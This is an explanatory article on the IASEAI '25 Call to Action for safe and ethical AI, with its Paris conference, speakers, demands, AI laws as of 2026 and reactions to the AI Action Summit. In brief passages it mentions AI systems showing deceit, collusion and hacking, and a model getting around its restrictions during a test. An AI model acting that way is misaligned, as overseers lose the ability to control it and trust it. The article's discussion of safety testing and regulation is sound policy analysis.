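# The IASEAI '25 Call to Action on Safe and Ethical AI

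## The association and the conference behind the statement

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024, issued the Call to Action in Paris on 7 February 2025, the last day of its first conference. Three days later, governments, companies and researchers met in the same city for the AI Action Summit. The association addressed the ten-point statement to lawmakers, academics and the public. Its demands include legally binding safety standards for AI developers, cooperation between countries and more public money for research.

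The association's name joins two lines of work that have often been pursued separately. People in AI safety worry mainly about accidents, misuse and loss of control as systems grow more capable. People in AI ethics have concentrated on harms already visible, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The two groups tend to disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the full range of mental tasks. Many safety researchers treat AGI as the central danger, while many ethicists regard talk of it as a distraction from the damage existing products do. The conference programme in Paris included both groups.

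### The association

IASEAI grew out of disappointment that progress towards cooperation between governments on AI had slowed. CDAC Network, a humanitarian communications group that later became an affiliate, traces the idea to the period after the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024 a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began setting up an organisation to represent civil society worldwide on the subject. It was incorporated as a non-profit in November 2024, about three months before it issued the Call to Action.

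Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Sources differ on his title at IASEAI, but "president" is the best supported for February 2025. Two accounts from the weeks around the conference use it. One is *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research institute at the University of Toronto, and the other is SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), which an attendee published on 10 February. A later declaration from The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, also lists him as president. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar the association held almost a year after the conference, calls him "president pro tempore", meaning president for the time being. That may have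 been his formal title all along, since the executive director, Mark Nitzberg, was also serving on an interim basis in 2026. Some descriptions call him co-director, but none of these accounts do.

The association's stated mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". That guarantee is hard to give for a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation, and testing it gives them evidence but no guarantee. Russell wants mathematical foundations that would support stronger assurances. In the webinar that Stellar Moments summarised, he compared AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers, then tells the regulator it can promise nothing because nobody knows how the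 birds work. He suggested that training ever larger opaque networks may be the wrong way to build systems that have to be safe.

The association received some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, spoke at the conference. The institute's grant notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the conference opened, lists a recommended $1.85 million for general support. A second notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), lists a further $1.95 million for general support in July 2026. The association does not accept corporate gifts and runs on volunteers, according to Stellar Moments. There is no evidence that the institute helped word the ten points, but its funding is relevant to judging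 the statement's independence.

IASEAI has since grown and changed. CDAC Network says the association has more than 2,000 members and a Council that develops its policies, with work divided among community, research, policy and education. The Council's community committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. CDAC Network calls this the "inaugural" Council and announced its own director's appointment to it some time after the Paris conference. The Council therefore probably had no part in the Call to Action, and membership of it is not evidence of support for the statement. The association held another conference in Paris, with UNESCO, in February 2026, which The Star covered in *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

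### Two days at the OECD

The first conference, IASEAI '25, took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 in Paris, at the Château de la Muette site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly rich countries coordinate economic policy. Attendance was free but by invitation. Applicants had to send either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Everyone else could watch a livestream, which the OECD publicised to journalists in its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025).

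Attendance figures conflict. CDAC Network mentions thousands of participants, which is unlikely for an invitation-only meeting in a conference centre unless the count includes people watching online. A figure of about 650 also circulates and is much more plausible for in-person attendance.

Over those two days the audience heard more than 40 talks. Russell opened with a warning, reported in Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was trying for a third option. He compared this to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

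The best-known speakers came from computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics a few months earlier for work on neural networks, gave a remote keynote on the first day about whether language models understand what they process. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, spoke about the risks of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Anca Dragan, who ran safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, discussed the path to AGI, which her company was trying to build, and Tegmark argued for doing without AGI.

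ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists keynotes by the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz on economic risk and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa on AI and the media. It also lists Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research on AI's environmental impact, Mitchell on ethical development, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, on global governance. The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, also spoke. On the second day, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, joined a panel on strategic foresight with the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the philosopher Toby Ord and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy non-profit.

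Smaller sessions dealt with technical research. One example gives the flavour. Companies commonly tune a language model by showing people pairs of answers, asking which they prefer and training the model towards the answers that win. To turn those choices into a score, developers often use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each answer *a* a number *r(a)* and assumes that people prefer *a* to *b* with probability

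e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Evi Micha treated this as a voting problem, since the score has to combine the preferences of many people who disagree. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, her talk showed that the usual model violates basic principles of social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and proposed other rules for learning the score. From the rest of the programme, SCTY noted GovSim, a simulation in which most AI agents failed to cooperate sustainably, and DarkBench, a test for manipulative design in AI products.

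Forrester, which advises companies, found academics, governments and the big AI developers at the conference but almost no ordinary businesses that buy and use AI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that sent a representative, observed in its report *IASEAI '25* (2025) that most attendees were already committed to AI safety. They still disagreed about a good deal. Forrester heard views on bias that ranged from resignation to mild optimism, with no agreement on how to measure it. The same report found that nearly all the prominent experts thought nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it.

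### Why it came out three days before the summit

The AI Action Summit was the third in a series. Governments first met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, specifically to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. A second meeting in Seoul in May 2024 received an interim scientific report on AI safety, and more companies presented safety frameworks there. France hosted the third, with India as co-chair. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that France renamed the event an "Action" summit and widened it to include innovation and economic opportunity. The leaders met on 10 and 11 February 2025, at the end of a week of events that had begun with official "Science Days" on 6 and 7 February, according to Murugesan (2025). The IASEAI conference took place on the same two days as the Science Days.

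This was the obvious moment to urge governments to keep safety on the agenda, because politicians, executives and reporters were already arriving in Paris and several IASEAI speakers were going on to the summit itself. In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Knott described a difficulty facing every side event that week, which was how to get its content into the agreements that leaders signed.

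The call was published on a Friday, three days before the summit began on the Monday. It could still influence what people said about the summit, but it had little chance of changing the declaration, which diplomats had already negotiated. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft of the declaration that member states' delegations received before the meeting. It was complete except for details such as the number of participating countries, which was still written as "XX".

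The OECD hosted the conference at its headquarters. On the morning the conference ended, it also launched there, in connection with the summit, a voluntary framework for companies to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, which is also voluntary. The Call to Action, which urges binding standards, was released there the same day. Nothing indicates that the OECD endorsed it.

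### Who wrote it and who signed it

The Schwartz Reisman Institute gives the most direct account of the statement's origin. It says IASEAI issued the ten points on the final day of the conference and that they were "derived from the research presented and the deliberations held" there. SCTY reports that Russell ended the event with calls to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. ICT4Peace also credits him with the closing statement, which it describes as a summary of the main discussions with some directions for the future. The Center for AI Policy also counts ten points but gives the intended readers as policymakers, researchers and industry leaders.

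None of these four accounts names a drafter or mentions a vote or a round of comments from participants. If participants had voted on the ten demands, reports by people who were there would probably have mentioned it. Most likely, a small group around the association's leadership wrote the text before or during the two-day conference and Russell presented it at the close, but this is an inference. "Derived from" could cover anything from a careful synthesis of the sessions to a list that the organisers had largely settled beforehand. The speakers covered a wide range of subjects and some of them disagreed, so somebody had to choose which ten points to include.

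In a comment accompanying the statement, Russell called the development of highly capable AI "likely to be the biggest event in human history" and said the world must make sure that it is "not the last event in human history". He added that the conference and the "cooperative spirit" of the summit series gave him hope, but that hope had to become action soon. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents these as Russell's own remarks on the need for action, separately from its description of the Call to Action's ten points.

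No public list of signatories is known. By contrast, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later campaign that Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, directed journalists to a web page with its full text and the names of all its signatories. An online form called *Sign the Call to Action for Safe & Ethical AI* invites people to sign a letter and have their names displayed publicly, but it names neither IASEAI nor a year. Nothing else ties the form to the February statement, so it is not evidence that anyone signed that statement.

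The public record therefore supports attributing the Call to Action only to IASEAI. Hinton, Bengio and Stiglitz spoke at the conference that produced it and may well agree with most of it, but speaking there did not make them signatories. Caution matters more with Dragan, Gill and Cormann, because naming any of them as a signatory could suggest that Google DeepMind, the United Nations or the OECD had backed binding rules. Russell undoubtedly supports the statement, but he is on record as presenting it in his role as the association's president, not as signing it individually.

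## What the ten points ask for

IASEAI posted the Call to Action on its website under the title "IASEAI'25 Official Statement". Published accounts of the conference do not reproduce the text and identify only five of its demands. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists three: acknowledging the importance of recent advances in AI, keeping AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increasing public funding for research. A later summary that cites the official statement repeats the demand for research funding and adds global cooperation and binding safety standards.

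None of these accounts describes the rest of the ten points. The conference programme is a poor guide to them because its topics ranged from energy use to voting theory and the speakers did not all agree. The five that are described may not be five separate points, since a summary can merge two points or pick out part of one. The missing wording matters most for the binding standards, because a law can require a developer to publish a plan, pass a test or obtain a licence, and these are very different demands.

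SCTY and the Schwartz Reisman Institute both name lawmakers, academics and the public as the statement's audience, which makes this the best-supported account. The Center for AI Policy's mention of industry leaders is easy to reconcile with it. Lawmakers would have to pass a binding standard and companies would have to obey it, so an attendee could fairly describe the standard as a priority for industry.

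### Recognising what AI can do

The demand for recognition is the vaguest of the five. A government could meet it with one sentence in a communiqué. Recognition would mean more if ministries changed their plans, for example by hiring people who can test advanced models.

Geoffrey Hinton argued in his keynote for taking the technology seriously. He said scientists needed to agree on whether AI understands in roughly the way people do, and he compared the present dispute to the one over climate change before scientists reached a consensus. He answered critics who call language models autocomplete by saying that human memory works in a similar way, reconstructing the past and sometimes getting it wrong. He added that AI systems have an advantage over people in sharing knowledge, because they can share trillions of bits at once while people pass it on in small pieces.

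Governments do not need to wait for that consensus. Max Tegmark told the same conference that the danger came from competent AI, whether or not it was conscious or evil. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if philosophers never agree on whether it understands what it is doing. At the association's 2026 conference, Stuart Russell argued that AI systems' behaviour and test results were "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers to act, according to The Star.

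Some critics think such warnings distract from real problems. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* called the risks that dominated earlier summits "far-fetched" and welcomed their disappearance from the agenda. Progress since then has made it hard to doubt that AI is becoming very capable, but it has not settled how likely humans are to lose control of it. A government could recognise AI's growing capabilities without accepting the most alarming claims about loss of control.

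### Preventing disruption

The known summaries do not specify which institutions the statement is meant to protect, or from what. Two speakers gave reasons for worrying about the economy and the media.

Joseph Stiglitz argued that the market would not make AI serve the public. Economists often use Adam Smith's "invisible hand" for the idea that people pursuing their own interests benefit everyone. Stiglitz said the hand often seems invisible because "it's not there". He reasoned that if a company's interests conflict with society's, its AI will probably serve the company. According to Knott, who attended, he used American healthcare as an example of this conflict and called trillion-dollar companies "testimony to regulatory failure". He expected AI to increase inequality, especially between countries, and thought one company might dominate if progress was fast. He proposed a combination of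 regulation, taxes and intellectual property rules.

One reply to Stiglitz is Forrester's argument that businesses buying AI have the most leverage to demand that it be safe and ethical. These businesses probably do have leverage over faults that hurt them, such as wrong answers or leaked data. But they have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to other people, such as voters who see fabricated news, and Stiglitz's argument is strongest for harms of that kind.

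A more serious difficulty is that regulators can fail too, because companies lobby them and agencies often depend on the industry for expertise. Stiglitz acknowledged that attempts to align AI with the good of society would always be imperfect, and even said that "getting alignment is essentially impossible". His argument supports having public rules but gives little reason to expect any particular rule to work.

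Maria Ressa said the online information system "rewards lying". Recommender algorithms determine what people see, commonly by predicting what will hold their attention, and an outrageous falsehood can hold it better than a careful correction. Ressa said this had helped autocratic leaders win elections, first in the Philippines and then in the United States. She said the AI researchers in the audience were among those responsible. Philip Chetwynd of the news agency Agence France-Presse called the emergency "existential".

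It is hard to show that algorithms decided an election, because voters also respond to prices, crime and the government's record, and countries with the same social media platforms have elected very different leaders. It is also unclear who would police the information system. Stiglitz wanted someone to detect and remove harmful content, but a government with that power can use it against its critics. Ressa knows this danger well, since a Philippine court convicted her of cyber libel in 2020. Rules that require platforms to explain their ranking systems or label synthetic images carry less of this risk than rules about which claims to remove.

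### Standards that nobody has written yet

Most AI safety commitments in early 2025 were voluntary. A week after the conference, the Center for AI Policy argued that voluntary commitments had proved insufficient and that safety should not depend on self-regulation by the companies advancing AI capabilities. However, nobody knows exactly what binding standards should require.

Gillian Hadfield accepted this but argued that governments should start anyway by "laying the groundwork", so that they would be able to act once they knew more. This could mean a register of the most capable models, legal powers to demand documents and a staff of engineers who can check what companies tell them.

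Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argued nearly the opposite, that AI was at such an early stage that regulation should give way to research, preferably by an international body that could look for both risks and benefits. Other researchers have proposed milestones for policy, starting with a workable classification of risks, followed by studies of marginal risk (the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that a large database of AI risks already exists and that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative. It also points out that the later milestones are essentially the first stages of regulation, so waiting for them before regulating makes little sense.

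Hadfield's argument is stronger, mainly because governments are slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may then need another five years to act on it. But under her approach, an agency with broad powers and no clear standards may make arbitrary decisions. In the notes she shared for the coming summit, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face sensibly proposed that governments demand only what is technically feasible.

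Tegmark wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Drug companies bring the FDA evidence and wait for a decision, he said, rather than telling it that they will inevitably release a product next year. He complained that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters had to meet more safety standards than AI did.

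AI models are harder to test than drugs. A clinical trial measures whether a particular dose helps people with a particular disease, and its patients are meant to resemble those who will later take the drug. A general-purpose model has no single use, customers find new uses after release, and some will try to make it do harm. Supporters of approval can answer that a model should stay off the market until its developer shows that it is safe. But experts have no agreed way to show this for the most capable models, so the rule might amount to a ban on them. Tegmark would probably accept that result, since he wants to prevent AGI.

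Tegmark proposed tool AI instead of AGI, meaning AI built for bounded tasks under human control, such as a program that looks for tumours in medical scans. He said that people want better healthcare and do not need AGI to get it. Yoshua Bengio also favoured constrained systems, and Margaret Mitchell said that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed."

The boundary between tool AI and AGI is difficult to maintain in practice. A language model that answers one question at a time is a tool, but if a programmer gives it a web browser and a loop that keeps prompting it, the same model can carry out a project on its own. Customers have a reason to prefer the model that works alone, because supervision takes staff time. A rule that protected tool AI and excluded AGI would therefore have to limit how people use models as well as how companies train them.

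### A new model under a binding standard

The known accounts of the Call to Action do not set out a procedure for a company that wants to sell access to a newly trained model, such as one that can run long software projects without help, but related proposals do. Some come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Russell helped to convene and which bring together scientists from China and the West. In a statement from Oxford, IDAIS (2023) asked for proof "to regulators' satisfaction", both during training and before deployment, that the most advanced systems would not cross red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that every country would prohibit. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from 2024, asked developers to submit a safety case for models above set thresholds and called for independent audits.

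A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other high-risk industries already use safety cases, and Benjamin Hilton of Britain's AI Safety Institute presented the method at the Paris conference.

The company would begin with a precise claim, perhaps that the model, sold with certain safeguards, will not give criminals substantial help in attacking a power grid. It might first try to show that the model lacks the skill to give such help. If tests reveal otherwise, the company must argue that its safeguards are good enough. It could submit records showing that filters block dangerous requests, staff spot suspicious accounts, and hired attackers failed to get past both.

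There is a statistical limit to what such tests can prove. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it would need about 3 million such attempts. Even then, the claim holds only if the tests resemble real attacks, and attackers look for methods that nobody has tested. These limits of testing are one reason the mathematical guarantees that Russell favours are attractive. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that he also discussed such guarantees at Oxford three weeks after the conference.

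A regulator would then judge the case, perhaps with help from an independent auditor. The reviewers would need access to the model itself, because a company that chooses all the tests can choose ones it expects to pass. They might approve the model, limit it to certain customers or reject it. After a rejection, the company could add safeguards and apply again. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, so a company that ignored the decision could lose its customers in every participating country.

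A refusal would not remove every danger, because the model would already exist on the company's computers, where employees could use it and spies could steal it. The Oxford statement demands proof during training to address this problem. Timing matters even more if the company intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because no regulator can recall every copy once other people have downloaded them.

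### What the law requires in December 2026

The same company would face a much lighter procedure under the main laws in Europe and the United States. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the example. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

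Its incident reports may not help much with that. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers harms such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the company's model got around its restrictions during a test but did no damage, the company might not have to report a serious incident, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

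The American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

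Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would let outsiders regularly examine a company's safety work, but they are not decisions on whether to release a particular model.

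Whether these four laws meet the demand for binding safety standards depends on the missing wording. They require large developers to disclose their plans and report certain failures, but none requires a developer to prove to a regulator, before release, that a new model is safe enough. There is also no evidence that the Call to Action caused any of them, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the conference.

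### Cooperation between countries

Tegmark argued that the United States and China should each regulate at home out of self-interest and then seek an international agreement. He called a race to AGI a "suicide race" because, he said, nobody knows how to control AGI, so each country would lose by building it, whoever got there first. He was answering a common objection to national rules, that a country restraining its own companies may lose the lead to a rival.

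This works only if both governments believe him about control. Neither has a reason to race if they think disaster is almost certain, but if they think they can probably control AGI, each may fear the other's victory more than an accident. The most dangerous case is in between, where the risk is high enough to threaten everyone but low enough for a government to gamble on. Even if they agreed about the danger, each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

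Countries now have more places to discuss AI governance than they did in February 2025. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the meeting to appeal for worldwide controls. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes regional efforts, including an African Union strategy and guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

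None of these efforts has produced a safety standard that developers everywhere must meet. Speakers on a 2026 summit panel that included Russell described AI governance as fragmented and non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. That September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of Tegmark's institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but said the urgency required practical solutions.

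### Public money for research

The case for publicly funded research follows from Stiglitz's point about incentives. A company has little reason to pay for a study that might delay its product, and it can keep an embarrassing result private. Public funding lets researchers do such studies and publish what they find. But they may still need the companies' models and expensive computers, so some of the money could end up with the firms they are supposed to examine. At another event in Paris that week, the economist Mariana Mazzucato noted how much public money had already gone into creating AI and complained that society was "socialising risks and privatising rewards".

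Some public research bodies existed before the conference. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with members from nine countries and the European Commission, and its mission is to advance the science of AI safety. The UN has since added an independent scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly held a briefing on it in June 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The known accounts of the Call to Action give no sum, deadline or baseline for the funding increase it sought, so it is unclear from them how much would be enough.

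## How the statement was received

The Call to Action attracted very little direct comment. Only two organisations seem to have discussed it more than briefly, and both had people at the conference. Attendees wrote more about the conference as a whole. The AI Action Summit, which took up some of the same questions three days later, received far more coverage than the statement or the conference. Readers can easily mistake reactions to the summit for reactions to the statement.

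No major newspaper, broadcaster or wire agency is known to have reported the ten points, although such a report may exist. Reporters preferred to quote famous scientists. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a story that The News International ran, quoted Max Tegmark telling France that there was "a big fork in the road" at the summit. A year later, AFP interviewed Stuart Russell at another AI summit, in New Delhi. The resulting Courthouse News story, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, led with his warning that competition between technology companies could wipe out humanity. News desks had less reason to cover the Call to Action, because it had no known list of famous signatories and came out on the Friday before a meeting of heads of government.

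### Two direct responses

The Schwartz Reisman Institute came closest to endorsing the statement. It summarised the ten points, quoted Russell's comment about the last event in human history and added that it "echoes Russell's sentiment", but it took no position on binding standards or any other particular demand. The institute also had ties to the conference through Geoffrey Hinton, who sits on its advisory board, and Gillian Hadfield, who is an affiliate.

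The Center for AI Policy was more critical. Its representative agreed that AI was advancing faster than governments' ability to manage it, but argued that safety "cannot be just a discussion among those who already agree" on regulation. The representative said supporters would have to engage people who resist regulation because of economic competition, national security or a general dislike of government oversight. The center suggested compromises, such as letting the rules change as the technology does and sorting AI products by risk. Under a risk-based system, a company whose model could help somebody make a pathogen might face strict requirements, while one selling scheduling software would face almost none.

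The centre also wanted governments to turn broad principles into enforceable measures. That is sensible, but it makes the sceptics harder to persuade, because many of them object to enforcement. Sorting products by risk would reassure small companies. It would do less to reassure the few companies that build the most capable models, or governments that want those companies to beat foreign rivals, because those models would be in the strictest category.

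### Accounts of the conference

Forrester regretted the absence of ordinary businesses and tried to interest them by putting the conference's concerns in commercial terms. It said that misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its owner wants, was inevitable and already threatened companies that use AI. It was more hopeful about explaining how language models work, because researchers were making progress in studying their internal mechanisms. In the meantime, it advised companies to make sure they could trace and observe what their systems do. Forrester sells advice to businesses, so it has a reason to tell them they have a problem. But even companies that don't believe AI could cause human extinction have reason to worry about a chatbot that promises customers refunds the company never intended to give.

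Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors (the study of how people and technology work together) who attended the conference, wrote a longer reflection. *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, published by the University of the Sunshine Coast after first appearing in The Conversation, argues that governments and the public disregard AI safety because they hold reassuring beliefs that are no longer true. Two of these are that AGI is science fiction and that today's narrower systems are nothing to worry about. Salmon replied that many experts think AGI is close, and that existing systems already contribute to fatal crashes, cyber incidents and biased decisions. His concerns span the old division between AI safety and AI ethics, which the association also wants to bridge.

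Salmon also rejected the belief that current AI is too stupid to be hard to control. Like Tegmark, he thought the danger did not depend on whether AI systems were truly intelligent, and he pointed out that existing systems had already shown deceit, collusion and hacking.

Salmon's remaining two myths bear on the demand for binding standards. He called regulation crucial but only part of a network of controls that includes training, research and systems for learning from incidents. He also argued that risk comes from the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines around an AI system. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans as accurately as its developer promised. Patients may still be harmed if busy doctors stop checking its results, or if a second program automatically books treatments based on them. A standard that covered only the developer's model would miss these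 risks. Salmon did not mention the ten points, so his essay is evidence of how one attendee responded to the conference, but not of whether the statement had support.

The Global Governance Institute's *AI's Fast-Forward Button* described experts at both the conference and the summit "straining to be heard" over industry lobbyists and governments pursuing national advantage.

### The summit's declaration and the five known demands

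The declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) overlaps with the Call to Action. The signatories recognised AI's importance in one sentence, calling its rapid development "a major paradigm shift". On disruption, they announced a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which now exist.

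A new platform for "public interest AI" came closest to providing more public money for research. It was meant to support shared data, computing power, training and audits. Some of that could help safety researchers, but its main purpose was to spread access to AI and reduce the gap between rich and poor countries.

Governments proposed no binding standards. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and repeated that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". They did not say what developers must do to achieve this, and their text does not mention AGI or humans losing control of AI.

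*France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, slightly overstates the change in concluding that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, since the word appears in them several times. But it is convincing about what people chose to talk about. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had kept that promise by the time of the Paris summit, but none presented a framework there. They used the stage to talk about innovation and new products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

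Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists the conference speakers Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa among the notable people at the summit. CSIS found plenty of discussion of losing control of AI at the roughly 100 side events, but thought that researchers and civil society groups "seemed to be having an entirely separate" summit from industry and investors.

Critics who cared about safety were scathing about the Paris summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused President Emmanuel Macron of turning it into a showcase for French technology companies. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called it "coordination against AI Safety". He also described the earlier Bletchley declaration as the usual diplomatic prose, valuable mainly because all the key parties had acknowledged that there were risks, so Paris was a retreat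 from a fairly modest position. Agreement was also harder to reach in Paris because more people took part. By CSIS's count, France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people representing 30 countries.

Others were pleased. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) thought reporters had paid too much attention to the supposed victory of innovation over regulation, and that the shift away from extreme risks mattered more. That view is compatible with wanting strict rules on AI, such as rules against discrimination in hiring.

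### Who signed and who refused

Counts of the signatories differ. The Canadian text lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60. Reports of "60 countries" probably treat the two blocs as countries. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action gives 63 signatories, 61 of them countries. Late signatures may explain most of the differences. Reuters reported that the French presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Every count includes China and excludes the United States and Britain.

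A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with.

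Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington, but Downing Street denied it. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated reason for refusing. But a government that finds a declaration too weak can usually sign it and ask for more, so concern about relations with the United States probably played some part.

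The American government gave no immediate explanation for not signing. CSIS says it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it found vague and unambitious. Because the declaration contained no binding safety standards, the speeches are better evidence of attitudes toward such standards than the refusals to sign.

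### The case against new rules

The American vice president, JD Vance, opened by telling delegates "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes him as saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He expected AI to make workers more productive and said it would "never replace human beings". He gave the EU's data protection law as an example of harmful regulation, saying it made selling in Europe so complicated that small companies were discouraged from trying.

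R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, praised this as a defence of permissionless innovation, the idea that companies should be free to release a product without asking a regulator first, and that governments should step in when something goes wrong. This works well for most software, because mistakes are usually easy to correct and regulators learn more from real failures than from guesses. But it works badly for harm that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic. Vance's point about small companies is a good argument for exempting them, as New York's law will do, but a much weaker argument for exempting the largest companies.

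Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and also a guest at the summit, has long argued that governments should regulate uses of AI but not research and development. This approach would protect universities and small laboratories, but rules about uses would come too late if a model can do serious damage while it is still inside the company that trained it.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations for the summit. She said beforehand that the agenda left out the possibility of an AI system escaping human control because "There's no evidence of that risk today." She described the period around the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment" and wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. She also thought companies had already made quite a lot of commitments. Margaret Mitchell, who spoke at the IASEAI conference, partly shared her impatience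 and had complained that much of the talk about existential harm gave policymakers nothing they could act on now.

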